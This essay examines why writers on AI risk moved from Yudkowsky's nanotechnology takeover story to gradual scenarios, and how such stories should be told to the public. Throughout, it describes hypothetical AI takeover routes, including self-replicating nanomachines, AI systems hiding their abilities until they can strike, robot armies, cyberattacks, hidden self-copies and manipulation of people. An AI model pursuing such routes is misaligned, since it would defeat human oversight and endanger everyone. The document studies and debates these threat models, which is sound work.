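In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI wins by building molecular machines. In the story he published with Soares in 2025, people have already lost by the time the machines arrive. In between, Christiano, Karnofsky and Carlsmith each made a case for takeover that doesn't depend on such machines. Perhaps people who worry about AI had stopped believing in nanotechnology. Or perhaps, as a reader suspected of MIRI in 2014, they wanted a plausible story to convince people. There are at least five possible explanations, and each should show up differently in their writing.

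| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Authors came to doubt nanotechnology | They once relied on it and now give scientific reasons against it |
| They came to expect a slower takeoff | They say AI will spread through the economy before any system could build such machines, and their forecasts moved as machine learning advanced |
| New authors took over the writing | The older authors keep the older story, and the people who tell the newer one never held it |
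| They wanted a weaker-premise argument | They say the danger remains without the stronger assumption, and they don't deny the assumption |
| They were addressing a wider audience | They say that readers find the older story hard to believe, or they tell colleagues one story and the public another |

A weaker-premise argument reaches the same conclusion from assumptions that more people accept, without denying the stronger ones. Making one is easy to confuse with writing for a wider audience, which also favors widely accepted assumptions. But such an argument is useful even among people who all believe in nanotechnology, because their conclusion would still have support if they were wrong about it. Several of these explanations can apply to the same author, and authors may have reasons they don't state.

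### The author who kept nanotechnology

Yudkowsky kept using the nanotechnology example long after others had stopped. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is his numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In the second item, he claims that a sufficiently capable mind, given any reasonably good way of affecting the world, would easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He says he usually uses nanotechnology as his example because people have analysed in some detail the least it could achieve. He calls this scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well.

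The steps are almost the same as in 2008, from the emailed DNA sequences to the person who mixes the proteins. He adds what he calls diamondoid bacteria, which run on sunlight, copy themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone on a timer. He also says that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. That removes one objection to the scenario, but predicting a protein's shape is much less than designing a factory.

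Nanotechnology also appears in parts of the list that aren't about how an AI would win. Yudkowsky thinks a developer with a safe AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is to use nanomachines to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He also argues that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI would have to learn on cheaper and safer tasks and then behave well on a far more dangerous one. Taking nanotechnology out of the list would therefore mean rewriting part of his case that alignment is difficult.

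Even so, Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't strictly depend on nanotechnology. His list of dangerous kinds of system includes some that build a "nanosystem", but also one that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself and one that manipulates people as if they were machinery. In 2022 he still illustrated the argument with nanotechnology, which fits the explanation that new authors brought the new stories, at least up to then. The 2025 book moves molecular machines to the end of the story but keeps them, which fits poorly with the idea that he had come to doubt them. The change of order might come from wanting weaker premises or from writing for general readers, but the story alone doesn't show which.

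### Did anyone give up on the chemistry?

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous writer titotal questioned whether the machines in this version of the story are feasible, drawing on experiments in mechanosynthesis, the building of structures by pushing atoms or small molecules into place. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, answered titotal's questions about the experiments.

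Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on LessWrong then disagreed about how much it would matter if titotal were right. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and always answers "by exploding the boiler" when people ask how. Learning that one person couldn't explode the boiler would be some evidence that the ship is safe from the saboteur. Another reader changed the example to be more like *AGI Ruin*. In this version, Alice publishes 43 points about why MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is lying around, will sink the ship, and her second point is that he won't find it difficult.

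The MacGyver version is closer to Yudkowsky's claim, which is mainly about what a clever enough mind could do. We learn less from ruling out one method when the saboteur is good at finding others. But we still learn something, because Yudkowsky chose this method as something a superintelligence could at least do. If the example he was most confident about fails, readers should put a little less trust in his other judgements of what is easy for a superintelligence.

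This critique came too late to explain the three best-known nanotechnology-free arguments, which Christiano wrote in 2019, Carlsmith in 2021 and Karnofsky in 2022. Others had already raised similar doubts, including the commenter on *For FAI* who arranges atoms for a living, but none of the three gives such doubts as a reason for his argument.

Some authors, including Cotra and Turchin, leave nanotechnology out of a takeover argument but still take it seriously, so doubts like titotal's are unlikely to explain their choice. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes nanotechnology among the dangers that rapid progress could bring.

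### The shift that people noticed

Three people at the time described how the case for worrying about AI was changing. One was Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report. In a 2018 London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he described the older case through its usual disaster story, in which a single AI system's abilities jump far ahead of everything else, somebody gives it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way nobody intended. He doubted that such a jump would happen. He also thought the story had the order backwards, since machine learning developers usually give a system its goal or feedback first and it becomes capable gradually.

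Tom Adamczewski did similar work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) identifies three features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from misaligned AI, AI abilities jump suddenly, and the likely result is an existential catastrophe. Much of the argument depends on the jump. Without it, no single system would be far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. People could also learn by trial and error, and weaker systems would probably try to deceive people and get caught before a stronger one succeeded. Adamczewski observed that Christiano and Grace had dropped the jump but kept the concern about misalignment, while others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. He thought these newer arguments were generally less detailed.

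Ngo (2019) counted six distinct arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, and later listed four changes in the field over the previous decade. First, researchers worried more about how to make an AI pursue a goal, even when they know exactly what the goal should be. Second, they worried less about an AI that rapidly improves itself and more about the effects of growing computing power, and more of them expected a slow takeoff. Third, they paid more attention to aligning AI built by existing methods. Fourth, they had criticised the claim that any highly capable AI must single-mindedly maximise something.

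Nanotechnology isn't in Garfinkel's account of the disaster story, among Adamczewski's three features, or on Ngo's list of changes. People probably never debated it as a separate premise. It was part of the story of the jump, because an AI that races ahead inside one laboratory needs some quick and secret way to act on the physical world. An AI that companies have already connected to factories and bank accounts doesn't need one. So people who stopped expecting a jump could drop nanotechnology from their arguments without deciding whether it would work.

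A commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* suggested a related reason. Successes in narrow AI had made it easier to believe that people could build a dangerous system one ability at a time. If taking over the world requires five abilities instead of five hundred, there is no need to assume that the AI must first improve itself enormously to get the rest. The commenter thought the arguments had mostly changed in emphasis, though a few people had also changed their minds.

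### Changed minds or new people?

Observers disagreed about whose views had changed. In a later question-and-answer session, Garfinkel wrote that many people, himself included, had grown more sceptical of the older arguments over the previous two or three years. He credited this partly to a 2018 post in which Christiano argued against a fast takeoff, and saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written that post in the mid-2000s. If he is right, changing people's minds took a better argument but did not require progress in machine learning.

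Another participant, Max Daniel, didn't recognise this picture. He thought any large change of view must have happened mostly among people he rarely met, or more than three years earlier. He believed some people had raised new concerns, while others, such as Christiano, might only have explained in public what they had always thought. Daniel also suggested that part of the change came from newcomers with a background in machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the people Daniel had named, Shah included, didn't have that background. Shah suspected they had chosen to work on machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel accepted the correction. The exchange supports the explanation that new people wrote the new arguments, but it suggests they formed their views by considering the older arguments and rejecting some of them.

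One reader of Adamczewski's study thought that some people in 2010 surely already saw bad people using AI as the main danger, and that by 2019 the community simply counted more of them as members. Another pointed out that many people who worried about a sudden jump had always given it less than an even chance but thought it was worth preparing for.

The same dispute continued in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026). One commenter recalled finding it completely implausible, around 2018, that a first AI would improve itself in days or months before anything comparable existed. The commenter added that people now say they only thought this possible and never predicted it, and allowed that this may be true. Another replied that Yudkowsky, in his 2008 chapter, is explicitly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and concentrates on surviving the fastest plausible case. That reading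 is fair, since the chapter presents its own story as an example. If early authors were preparing for the worst case and later authors describe the most likely one, comparing their work exaggerates how much anyone's beliefs changed.

### Christiano

Christiano wrote in 2019 that the stereotyped picture of a sudden AI coup is "probably not what failure will look like". He applied this prediction to nanotechnology in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He argued that Yudkowsky describes what would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, whereas he expects many weaker systems to come first. By the time an AI could defeat people decisively with nanotechnology, he expects other AI systems to have either killed people "in more boring ways" or made human research and development far more advanced.

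He argues that training would weed out the kind of system Yudkowsky often imagines, which hides its abilities until it can strike, because developers constantly reward systems for doing impressive things. People would therefore see AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology. Somebody who is sure that nanotechnology would work could accept this objection, because it concerns the order of events in Yudkowsky's story.

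It is less clear whether Christiano changed his mind. In the AXRP (2021) interview, Filan asked how an AI with the wrong goals could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano said the comparison was "not that bad" and that he might disagree about this with some others who work on alignment. His answer sounds like a long-standing disagreement with other researchers, which fits Daniel's suspicion that Christiano had long held these concerns.

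His comments under the 2019 post show that he also wanted weaker premises. He thought it important to describe failure in a "business as usual" world so that people could separate objections to the idea that there is any risk from objections to things that would make it worse, such as a fast takeoff or a war. He meant part of the post to be reasonably accurate regardless of his own views on very rapid technological change. He did expect such change, and thought catastrophically dangerous AI would probably arrive only shortly before it. He admitted that the post was misleading in this respect, because the gradual stage might look very brief to an onlooker.

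Christiano's optimism also affected his choice of story. In the comments he said that people who think things will probably go well find near misses, where most of the problem was solved, the most realistic failures, while people who expect things to go badly find total failure more realistic. Christiano was in the first group in 2019, so it was natural for him to tell a story in which AI systems behave acceptably for a long time before anything breaks. Yudkowsky is in the second group. In 2022 he would have settled for a less than even chance that an AI kills over a billion people.

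There is less evidence that Christiano was trying to make the danger more palatable to a wider audience. He did think that common sense would greet "robots kill everyone" with disbelief, and would be right to blame the earlier moment when everything got out of control. He also worried that people who picture killer robots would think alignment only means telling an AI not to kill anyone, and underestimate its difficulty. But when Carl Shulman complained that a Vox article had described the post as involving no robot armies, Christiano agreed that they were an important aspect of Part II and that people had misunderstood how his scenario ends. In 2022 he said that people consistently replace the risk of an abrupt AI coup with "more boring stories", a complaint that someone trying to reassure general readers would be unlikely to make.

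Christiano's expectations about takeoff may have changed since. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which he put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 per cent. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The report is second-hand, and a takeoff that does not meet this definition could still take years and involve AI throughout the economy. If the report is accurate, Christiano now thinks a slow takeoff is less likely than not, so the case for his gradual story depends more on the value of weak premises than it did when he wrote it.

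### Karnofsky

Karnofsky is the clearest case of an author choosing an argument with his readers in mind. He begins his 2022 essay by saying that many people have trouble taking misaligned AI seriously. They expect the danger to come from people misusing AI and find the idea of AI going to war with humanity "comical and wild". He says he will try to make the idea feel more serious and real, and he calls his main point unoriginal.

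But he presents the argument from human-level AI as an addition to Bostrom's, which he doesn't treat as discredited. He sets out Bostrom's version, including weapons that an AI could build quickly and cheaply, and tells readers who already find it convincing that they can skip ahead. His claim that the danger doesn't rely on superintelligence is nearly an explicit statement of the weaker-premise argument. It would help the reader Turchin describes, who multiplies two small probabilities together.

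Nothing in the essay suggests that Karnofsky doubted nanotechnology. He may well have thought about it, since GiveWell, which he co-founded, had interviewed Drexler on the subject. He also doesn't seem to have left it out because he expected a slower takeoff, since he thinks the AI copies could improve their own efficiency and set off explosive growth in their numbers.

Daniel recalled that Karnofsky published a post in September 2016 about coming to take the risk from AI more seriously, which had major consequences because Open Philanthropy's priorities changed with his. Karnofsky had once found the subject hard to take seriously, which may help explain why he wrote for people who still did, but this is a guess, and the essay doesn't make the connection.

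### Carlsmith

In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith cites Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo for the view that the arguments have drifted, and says he sees some drift in some places. But he says the "basic thrust" has been pretty constant for him and various others he knows: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were wrong, might by default have a reason to disempower people. Unlike some writers, he doesn't treat a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to this argument.

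By his own account, Carlsmith kept the part of the older case that he had always found convincing and dropped the rest. The result is an argument with weaker premises, and the shift looks like what Ngo called a change of emphasis. But this is one person's account of his own past views, given after others had suggested that the reasons were changing, so it can't establish what the rest of the field believed.

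In his introduction, Carlsmith lists ways his approach differs from others. He concentrates less on a fast takeoff by one dominant AI, and he responds to objections raised since the early work and since machine learning became prominent. He does not list doubt about nanotechnology. One of the critics he cites is Drexler, whose proposed nanotechnology had featured in older takeover stories. By 2019 Drexler was arguing that advanced AI might take the form of a large collection of services instead of a single independent agent, an objection the newer argument had to meet.

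Carlsmith's report is written for people who will argue with it. It defines its terms carefully and attaches a probability to each of six premises, and he hopes to set out the claims in a way that makes debate productive. Nothing in the introduction suggests that he simplified the argument for the general public. He may have expected his readers to reject a story about nanotechnology, but he doesn't say so.

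The table compares the evidence for the three authors.

| Explanation | Christiano | Karnofsky | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to doubt nanotechnology | No evidence; he objects to the order of events | No evidence | No evidence |
| Came to expect a slower takeoff | Expected one, but perhaps always had | Some evidence against | Doesn't assume a fast one, but reports no change of view |
| New author with other views | Likely | Partly; he joined later but accepts the older case too | Likely |
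| Wanted weaker premises | Stated | Stated | Stated, about takeoff |
| Addressed a wider audience | Mixed | Stated | No evidence |

### Does the change count against the conclusion?

Garfinkel thought that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, people may be looking for arguments to support what they already want to believe. He called this "justification drift" and compared it to a car's "check engine" light, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is broken. Ngo also called the growing number of arguments weak evidence against their quality. He listed six, including a superintelligence that single-mindedly maximises the wrong thing, AI systems that gradually come to own most of the economy, and people using AI to invent terrible weapons. He thought someone could believe any one of the six without believing the others.

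A commenter, David Moss, replied that the worrying pattern is narrower than this. It occurs when someone believes a conclusion for one reason, learns that the reason is weak, and switches to another without becoming any less confident. Having several good reasons at once is not a problem. Ngo's own example, which he credits to Beth Barnes, is that a person in the 1930s could sensibly have worried about nuclear weapons for several different reasons: they might be used deliberately, go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than anyone expected, or destabilise politics.

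By Moss's standard, leaving out nanotechnology isn't very suspicious, because the writers who did so don't seem to have based their belief in takeover on nanotechnology and then lost faith in it. Changing views about takeoff are a better example of what Garfinkel feared. He stopped finding the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety as a high priority. He had other reasons for giving it that priority, and he also thought the published arguments were not decisive, so he doesn't seem to have kept all his old confidence.

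Wei Dai, an early participant in these discussions, thought the suspicion was unfair to the field's founders. He said that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared early on, but nobody had written them up clearly. He and others had worried years before that a world of competing AI systems might turn out badly, which is close to Christiano's theme. Ngo apologised and said he had meant to assess the field as a whole. Dai then argued that some people change their minds in any field, so this counts against AI safety only if it happens more often than one would expect in a field that really is important. Ngo disagreed, saying he had found more changes than he expected, which had made him slightly less confident.

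The changes in the arguments are evidence against the danger only to the extent that they would be more likely if the danger weren't real. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing this many changed arguments if the danger is real and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. A reader who thought the danger was 50 per cent likely to be real should then lower that estimate to about 43 per cent. If the two chances are equal, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent, however surprising the changes were. Nobody has good figures for either chance, but they would have to differ greatly to change a reader's estimate much.

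Ngo later withdrew part of his analysis, saying in a note at the top of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that his views had shifted significantly. He now sees his arguments about maximisers, about giving an AI the right goal and about AI built by existing methods, as well as the stronger version of his argument from AI's large impact, as facets of a single "second species" argument. It holds that humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so they should expect to lose control to something much more intelligent unless they find a reliable way to prevent it. He no longer really regards the argument that no human could be trusted with absolute power as a problem of AI safety. He also came to think that the post hadn't separated the arguments satisfactorily, which makes it weaker evidence that people kept changing their reasons.

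## Whether to leave nanotechnology out when addressing wider audiences

Christiano, Karnofsky and Carlsmith left nanotechnology out of their arguments. Anyone who explains AI risk to a wide audience has to decide whether to do the same, even if they think molecular nanotechnology is the most likely way for an AI to win. Most of the debate about whether they should took place in comment threads in 2022 and 2023.

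### Reasons to tell the ordinary story

A commenter on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list, made the simplest case for leaving nanotechnology out. If nanotechnology would be enough for a takeover but isn't necessary, a speaker can show that takeover is possible by describing a more plausible route, and still add that people should expect stranger things from something much smarter than they are. The commenter, who wasn't convinced that nanotechnology would work, wanted speakers to introduce their odd beliefs gently without misrepresenting them.

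In another discussion, a reader had assumed that Yudkowsky used "nanotech" as a stand-in for any technology that people can't yet imagine, and was surprised that he meant it literally. Yudkowsky answered that we basically know it is possible, and that people who hadn't grown up on Drexler's books might need an introduction to the design work. The reader agreed, and mentioned several social media posts in which people who doubted the danger from AI gave Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a key reason for rejecting the whole argument.

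Those sceptics were wrong to reject every route to takeover just because they doubted one, but a speaker can anticipate that mistake. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's scenarios mattered for planning because they could happen sooner and be harder to notice, but still found that they lost audiences more often than Christiano's did.

A few people tried leaving nanotechnology out. A commenter on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a 2023 LessWrong post, sometimes told sceptics a story about a disease whose only medicine is controlled by the AI. Listeners seemed to find this more convincing than Drexler's nanomachines and less like science fiction. Another commenter talked about ten engineered pandemics a month, and people took the danger seriously and appeared to change their priorities.

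The first of these commenters had tried the story on fewer than ten people. If seven out of nine had found it convincing, the true share among similar listeners could be anywhere between about 40 and 97 per cent. The listeners had also chosen to talk to somebody who worries about AI, so they may not resemble voters or officials. A proper experiment would give strangers different stories at random, with about 100 people for each story to detect a difference between one that convinces 40 per cent and one that convinces 60 per cent. It should question them again months later, since most of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had gone by then. It should also ask people what they thought the story claimed, because a convincing story can still leave them with the wrong idea.

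### Reasons to keep it in

A reply to the commenter under *AGI Ruin* gave advice for speakers who expect nanotechnology to matter and are talking to programmers wary of science fiction. It advised them to be patient, ask questions, show their reasoning and be open about beliefs that sound weird. It also advised them to at least mention nanotechnology, even if they then concentrate on something else.

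The two positions largely agree in calling for honesty and basing the argument on the ordinary route. They differ over whether to bring up nanotechnology unprompted, and here the reply seems right. Listeners who later learn that the speaker expected molecular machines may wonder what else the speaker left out. This concern doesn't apply to speakers who doubt nanotechnology.

A writer can follow this advice without frightening readers off. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) discusses *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On rereading the book, the reviewer found all the weird scenarios in it, including a passage about superminds whose concerns are as remote from ours as ours are from those of bacteria. Russell mentions these scenarios without dwelling on them. He starts with the present and the near future, uses them to establish that AI matters and that badly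 aligned AI could be dangerous, and discusses the far future only when he has to. Yudkowsky and Soares treated molecular machines in much the same way in their 2025 story.

Yudkowsky objected to the ordinary story in the 2023 thread, where he was defending his way of explaining nanotechnology to the public. Besides the manufacturing problem, he worried that a pandemic story would make people imagine Hollywood plots in which heroes beat the disease and hunt down the AI's hiding place. He wanted them to understand that his story is only a lower bound, and that "in real life you just fall over dead." He accepted that somebody might be able to make the argument using only biology, and perhaps should.

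A lower bound on what a superintelligence could do helps only if listeners accept it. Somebody who thinks Drexler's machines are impossible learns nothing from hearing that a superintelligence could at least build them. A pandemic is a weaker lower bound, but many more people accept it. The commenter with the medicine story said from experience that more people could understand that humans won't necessarily win just because they win in films than would accept any hint of Drexler's machines. Another participant pointed out that nanomachines also make people think of films, and recommended having several scenarios ready so that nobody fixes on one.

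Films are sometimes a reasonable guide. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends a comparison that people who write about AI often try to avoid. In the first film, a defence system instructed to eliminate threats decides that all humans are threats. In the second, the company behind it becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its unmanned bombers fly with a perfect record before the government funds the system that turns against everyone. That is quite close to Christiano's account of systems that gain influence by being useful. But the films are also about a resistance movement, and viewers may remember that part best.

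Keeping nanotechnology in also means explaining it, which is difficult. Yudkowsky wanted the public to see why machines could live and reproduce as bacteria do and yet be much stronger, so he told them that something like static cling holds proteins together, while far stronger bonds hold diamond together. A critic replied that living things are full of those stronger, covalent bonds. Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He admitted that the explanation doesn't work for bone, which is weaker than diamond mainly because of its irregular structure. A physicist in the thread suggested that it would be fairer to compare flesh with ice, and thought that the best carbon material anyone could engineer would be less than ten times stronger than biology's best, a far smaller gap than the difference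 between the bonds suggests.

Few listeners could follow the dispute over whether such nanotechnology is possible, and it doesn't settle whether an AI could take over. A speaker who describes a pandemic instead also faces technical disputes, but not about whether viruses are possible.

### How Vox read Christiano

The best-documented case of a milder story misleading people involves Christiano's 2019 post, which has no nanotechnology and no battle. Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that its first scenario ends in human irrelevance and doesn't exactly involve extinction. In his account, the second ends in a social breakdown, after which persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow.

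Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control. As Shulman understood the scenario, any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that humanity couldn't overcome. They could kill people, or take over the economy and use it for their own ends.

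The word "influence" caused part of the trouble. Matthews compared an AI to a start-up founder who has to influence investors, and concluded that machine learning would produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people. Christiano had meant control over events generally, with control of the military as a central example. He agreed that the word probably gave people the wrong idea and said he should change it. He had preferred it to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start an argument about what power is.

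Christiano also avoided emphasising robot armies because he expected failure soon after it became possible, and thought AI systems would have easier ways to win than a clean war against a united humanity. He thought a story about such a war makes unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman accepted that other means could work, but said that every version ends with AI systems controlling the means of force, and that pointing this out helps people understand the outcome. He suspected that Christiano's interest in how the world gets onto the bad path had interfered with explaining where it leads. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the ending and that a phrase such as "lots of obvious destruction" understates it, but he stood by his example of military leaders who give an order that nobody obeys.

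Shulman was less successful on Part I, the story about measurable goals. Christiano didn't expect robot armies in its early stages, because developers could probably train systems to avoid doing anything that people would find unacceptable on video. But he expected a robot takeover shortly afterwards, perhaps within about a year. So Matthews described the period Christiano wrote about fairly accurately but missed what came after it. His omission is partly understandable, because Christiano says in *What failure looks like* that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

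Specialists misread Christiano's *What failure looks like* too. Wei Dai at first thought it described every way that AI could go badly, partly because of a formatting error on the website. Christiano meant only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main or only danger unless the author kept repeating that it was one among many. Ben Pace's later summary of the discussion left open whether robot armies were a likely outcome. Another commenter doubted that AI systems would need an army at all, since they might win by manipulation and get rid of people afterwards, perhaps by persuading them to agree to a "euthanasia" whose meaning they didn't understand.

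Leaving out nanotechnology didn't cause the Vox misreading. Christiano could have described armed machines taking control of cities without mentioning nanotechnology, and Shulman later did something similar. The description of *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), half of a seven-hour podcast interview, lists what his AI might do: threaten everyone with biological weapons, take over physical infrastructure through cyberattacks, build mechanical armies, hide copies of itself that people can never eradicate, and offer technology to countries that cooperate. The host wrote that this half had the bigger effect on their worldview. This is the reaction of one listener who had already chosen to spend seven hours on the subject, but it suggests that an argument can be frightening without exotic technology.

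### Does the story change whenever someone refutes it?

One critic of the field compares its idea of doom to an onion with many layers, some worse than death and some less bad. People who stop believing in one layer move their anxiety to another. The critic calls this a "seven way motte-and-bailey", after the practice of retreating to an easily defended claim when attacked and returning to the bolder one later. In the critic's view, this makes people seem to agree more than they do about what will happen, and serves political purposes.

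One participant in the 2023 thread gave advice that would confirm the critic's suspicions. The participant wanted to tell people about engineered pandemics and ordinary robots. If listeners concluded that humanity could probably prevent this, the speaker could respond with a list of other, equally plausible scenarios. To a listener who has just found a flaw in the first scenario, the speaker will seem never to have intended to concede.

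The speaker may still be right, because a takeover needs only one route that works, and refuting one doesn't refute the others. If there are four independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If a critic shows that one of them can't work, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and after a second refutation it falls to 19 per cent. A speaker who still gives 34 per cent after two refutations hasn't taken them into account.

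In practice the routes aren't independent. If a speaker badly overestimated how easily an AI could build molecular machines, the same optimism may have affected their estimate for engineered viruses, so the probabilities of the other three routes should fall a little too. An objection to a shared assumption, such as that AI systems would cooperate against people, weakens all the routes, and switching to another route doesn't answer it.

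By Moss's standard, the charge is fair against people whose confidence never changes, but not against people who said from the start that they had several routes in mind and roughly how much they relied on each. The commenter who wanted several scenarios ready was closer to the second group, provided the listener hears about the scenarios before picking one apart. Garfinkel also keeps his reasons separate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he doubts the older arguments and also raises other concerns, such as AI making a permanently damaging conflict more likely. A listener can accept either the doubts or the concerns without the other.

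Another commenter asked believers what would surprise them, and whether an AI trying and failing to betray people would count against the danger. Events can't support a theory that rules nothing out. Scenarios without nanotechnology do better by this standard, because researchers can already test the abilities they require. If AI systems kept getting better at breaking into networks but stayed poor at hiding in them for years, Ord's and Karnofsky's scenarios would look less likely. It is much harder to think of a test in the next few years that could make a scenario less likely if it relies on molecular machines that only a superintelligence could design.

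### When it is fair to leave a premise out

It is legitimate to argue from weaker premises if the conclusion follows from the premises given and the speaker would still hold it, as strongly as stated, if the omitted premise were false. Karnofsky's argument about human-level AI meets both conditions. It doesn't need molecular machines, and he is open about the premise it does need, that the systems would want to attack. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* addresses that premise separately, arguing that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

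A numerical example makes the second condition clearer. Suppose a speaker thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI could build molecular machines, and that an AI that attacked would win 90 per cent of the time with them and 30 per cent of the time without. Her overall estimate that an attack would succeed is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent. She can honestly tell an audience that rejects nanotechnology that the chance is 30 per cent even on their assumptions. If she tells them only about hacking and pandemics but gives the figure as 78 per cent, 48 of those percentage points come from a possibility she hasn't mentioned.

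A hidden premise can also affect what a speaker asks people to do. Commenters in one thread sorted takeovers into three kinds, and one commenter proposed a response to each kind.

| Kind of takeover | What the AI does | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| "Foom" | Becomes very capable very fast and soon needs nobody | Pause AI development so that it can't begin |
| "Thump" | Gains a base more slowly, such as a country that nobody can conquer | Pay for controllable AI and build matching weapons |
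| "Whimper" | Gradually makes people irrelevant until nobody can switch AI off | Improve human abilities, for example with brain implants, and speed up their approval |

Another commenter thought that almost entirely separate measures would help against the first kind and the third. That is too strong, since slower development would give people more time in both cases. But speed greatly affects whether a partial agreement is worth having.

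Suppose ten equally powerful blocs could build dangerous AI and nine agree to stop. The tenth has a tenth of the total resources and must double them about 3.3 times to make up for the other nine. The commenter who raised this case assumed an AI that could double its resources every week, in which case the agreement delays a takeover by 23 days. If factories and robots double once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible, the delay is more than three years, which may be long enough to persuade or restrain the tenth bloc.

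Suppose a speaker privately expects molecular machines to bring doubling every week, but thinks legislators would laugh at them. She describes companies and armies slowly handing their work to AI, then asks for a worldwide ban with no exceptions. The legislators offer her a treaty among the nine willing blocs, with inspections and a review every two years. Given her story, this is a sensible offer. She thinks it is nearly worthless, but she can't explain why without the premise she left out.

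She could have told the legislators the gradual story, asked for the treaty, and added that she also sees a real chance of something much faster, which the treaty wouldn't stop. Some of them would probably laugh. One commenter thought it particularly hard to ask for laws against something that has never happened and sounds like implausible science fiction, and understood why people who expect a very fast takeoff are pessimistic about government. But the legislators would at least know which part of her request depended on nanotechnology, and could ask a chemist about it.
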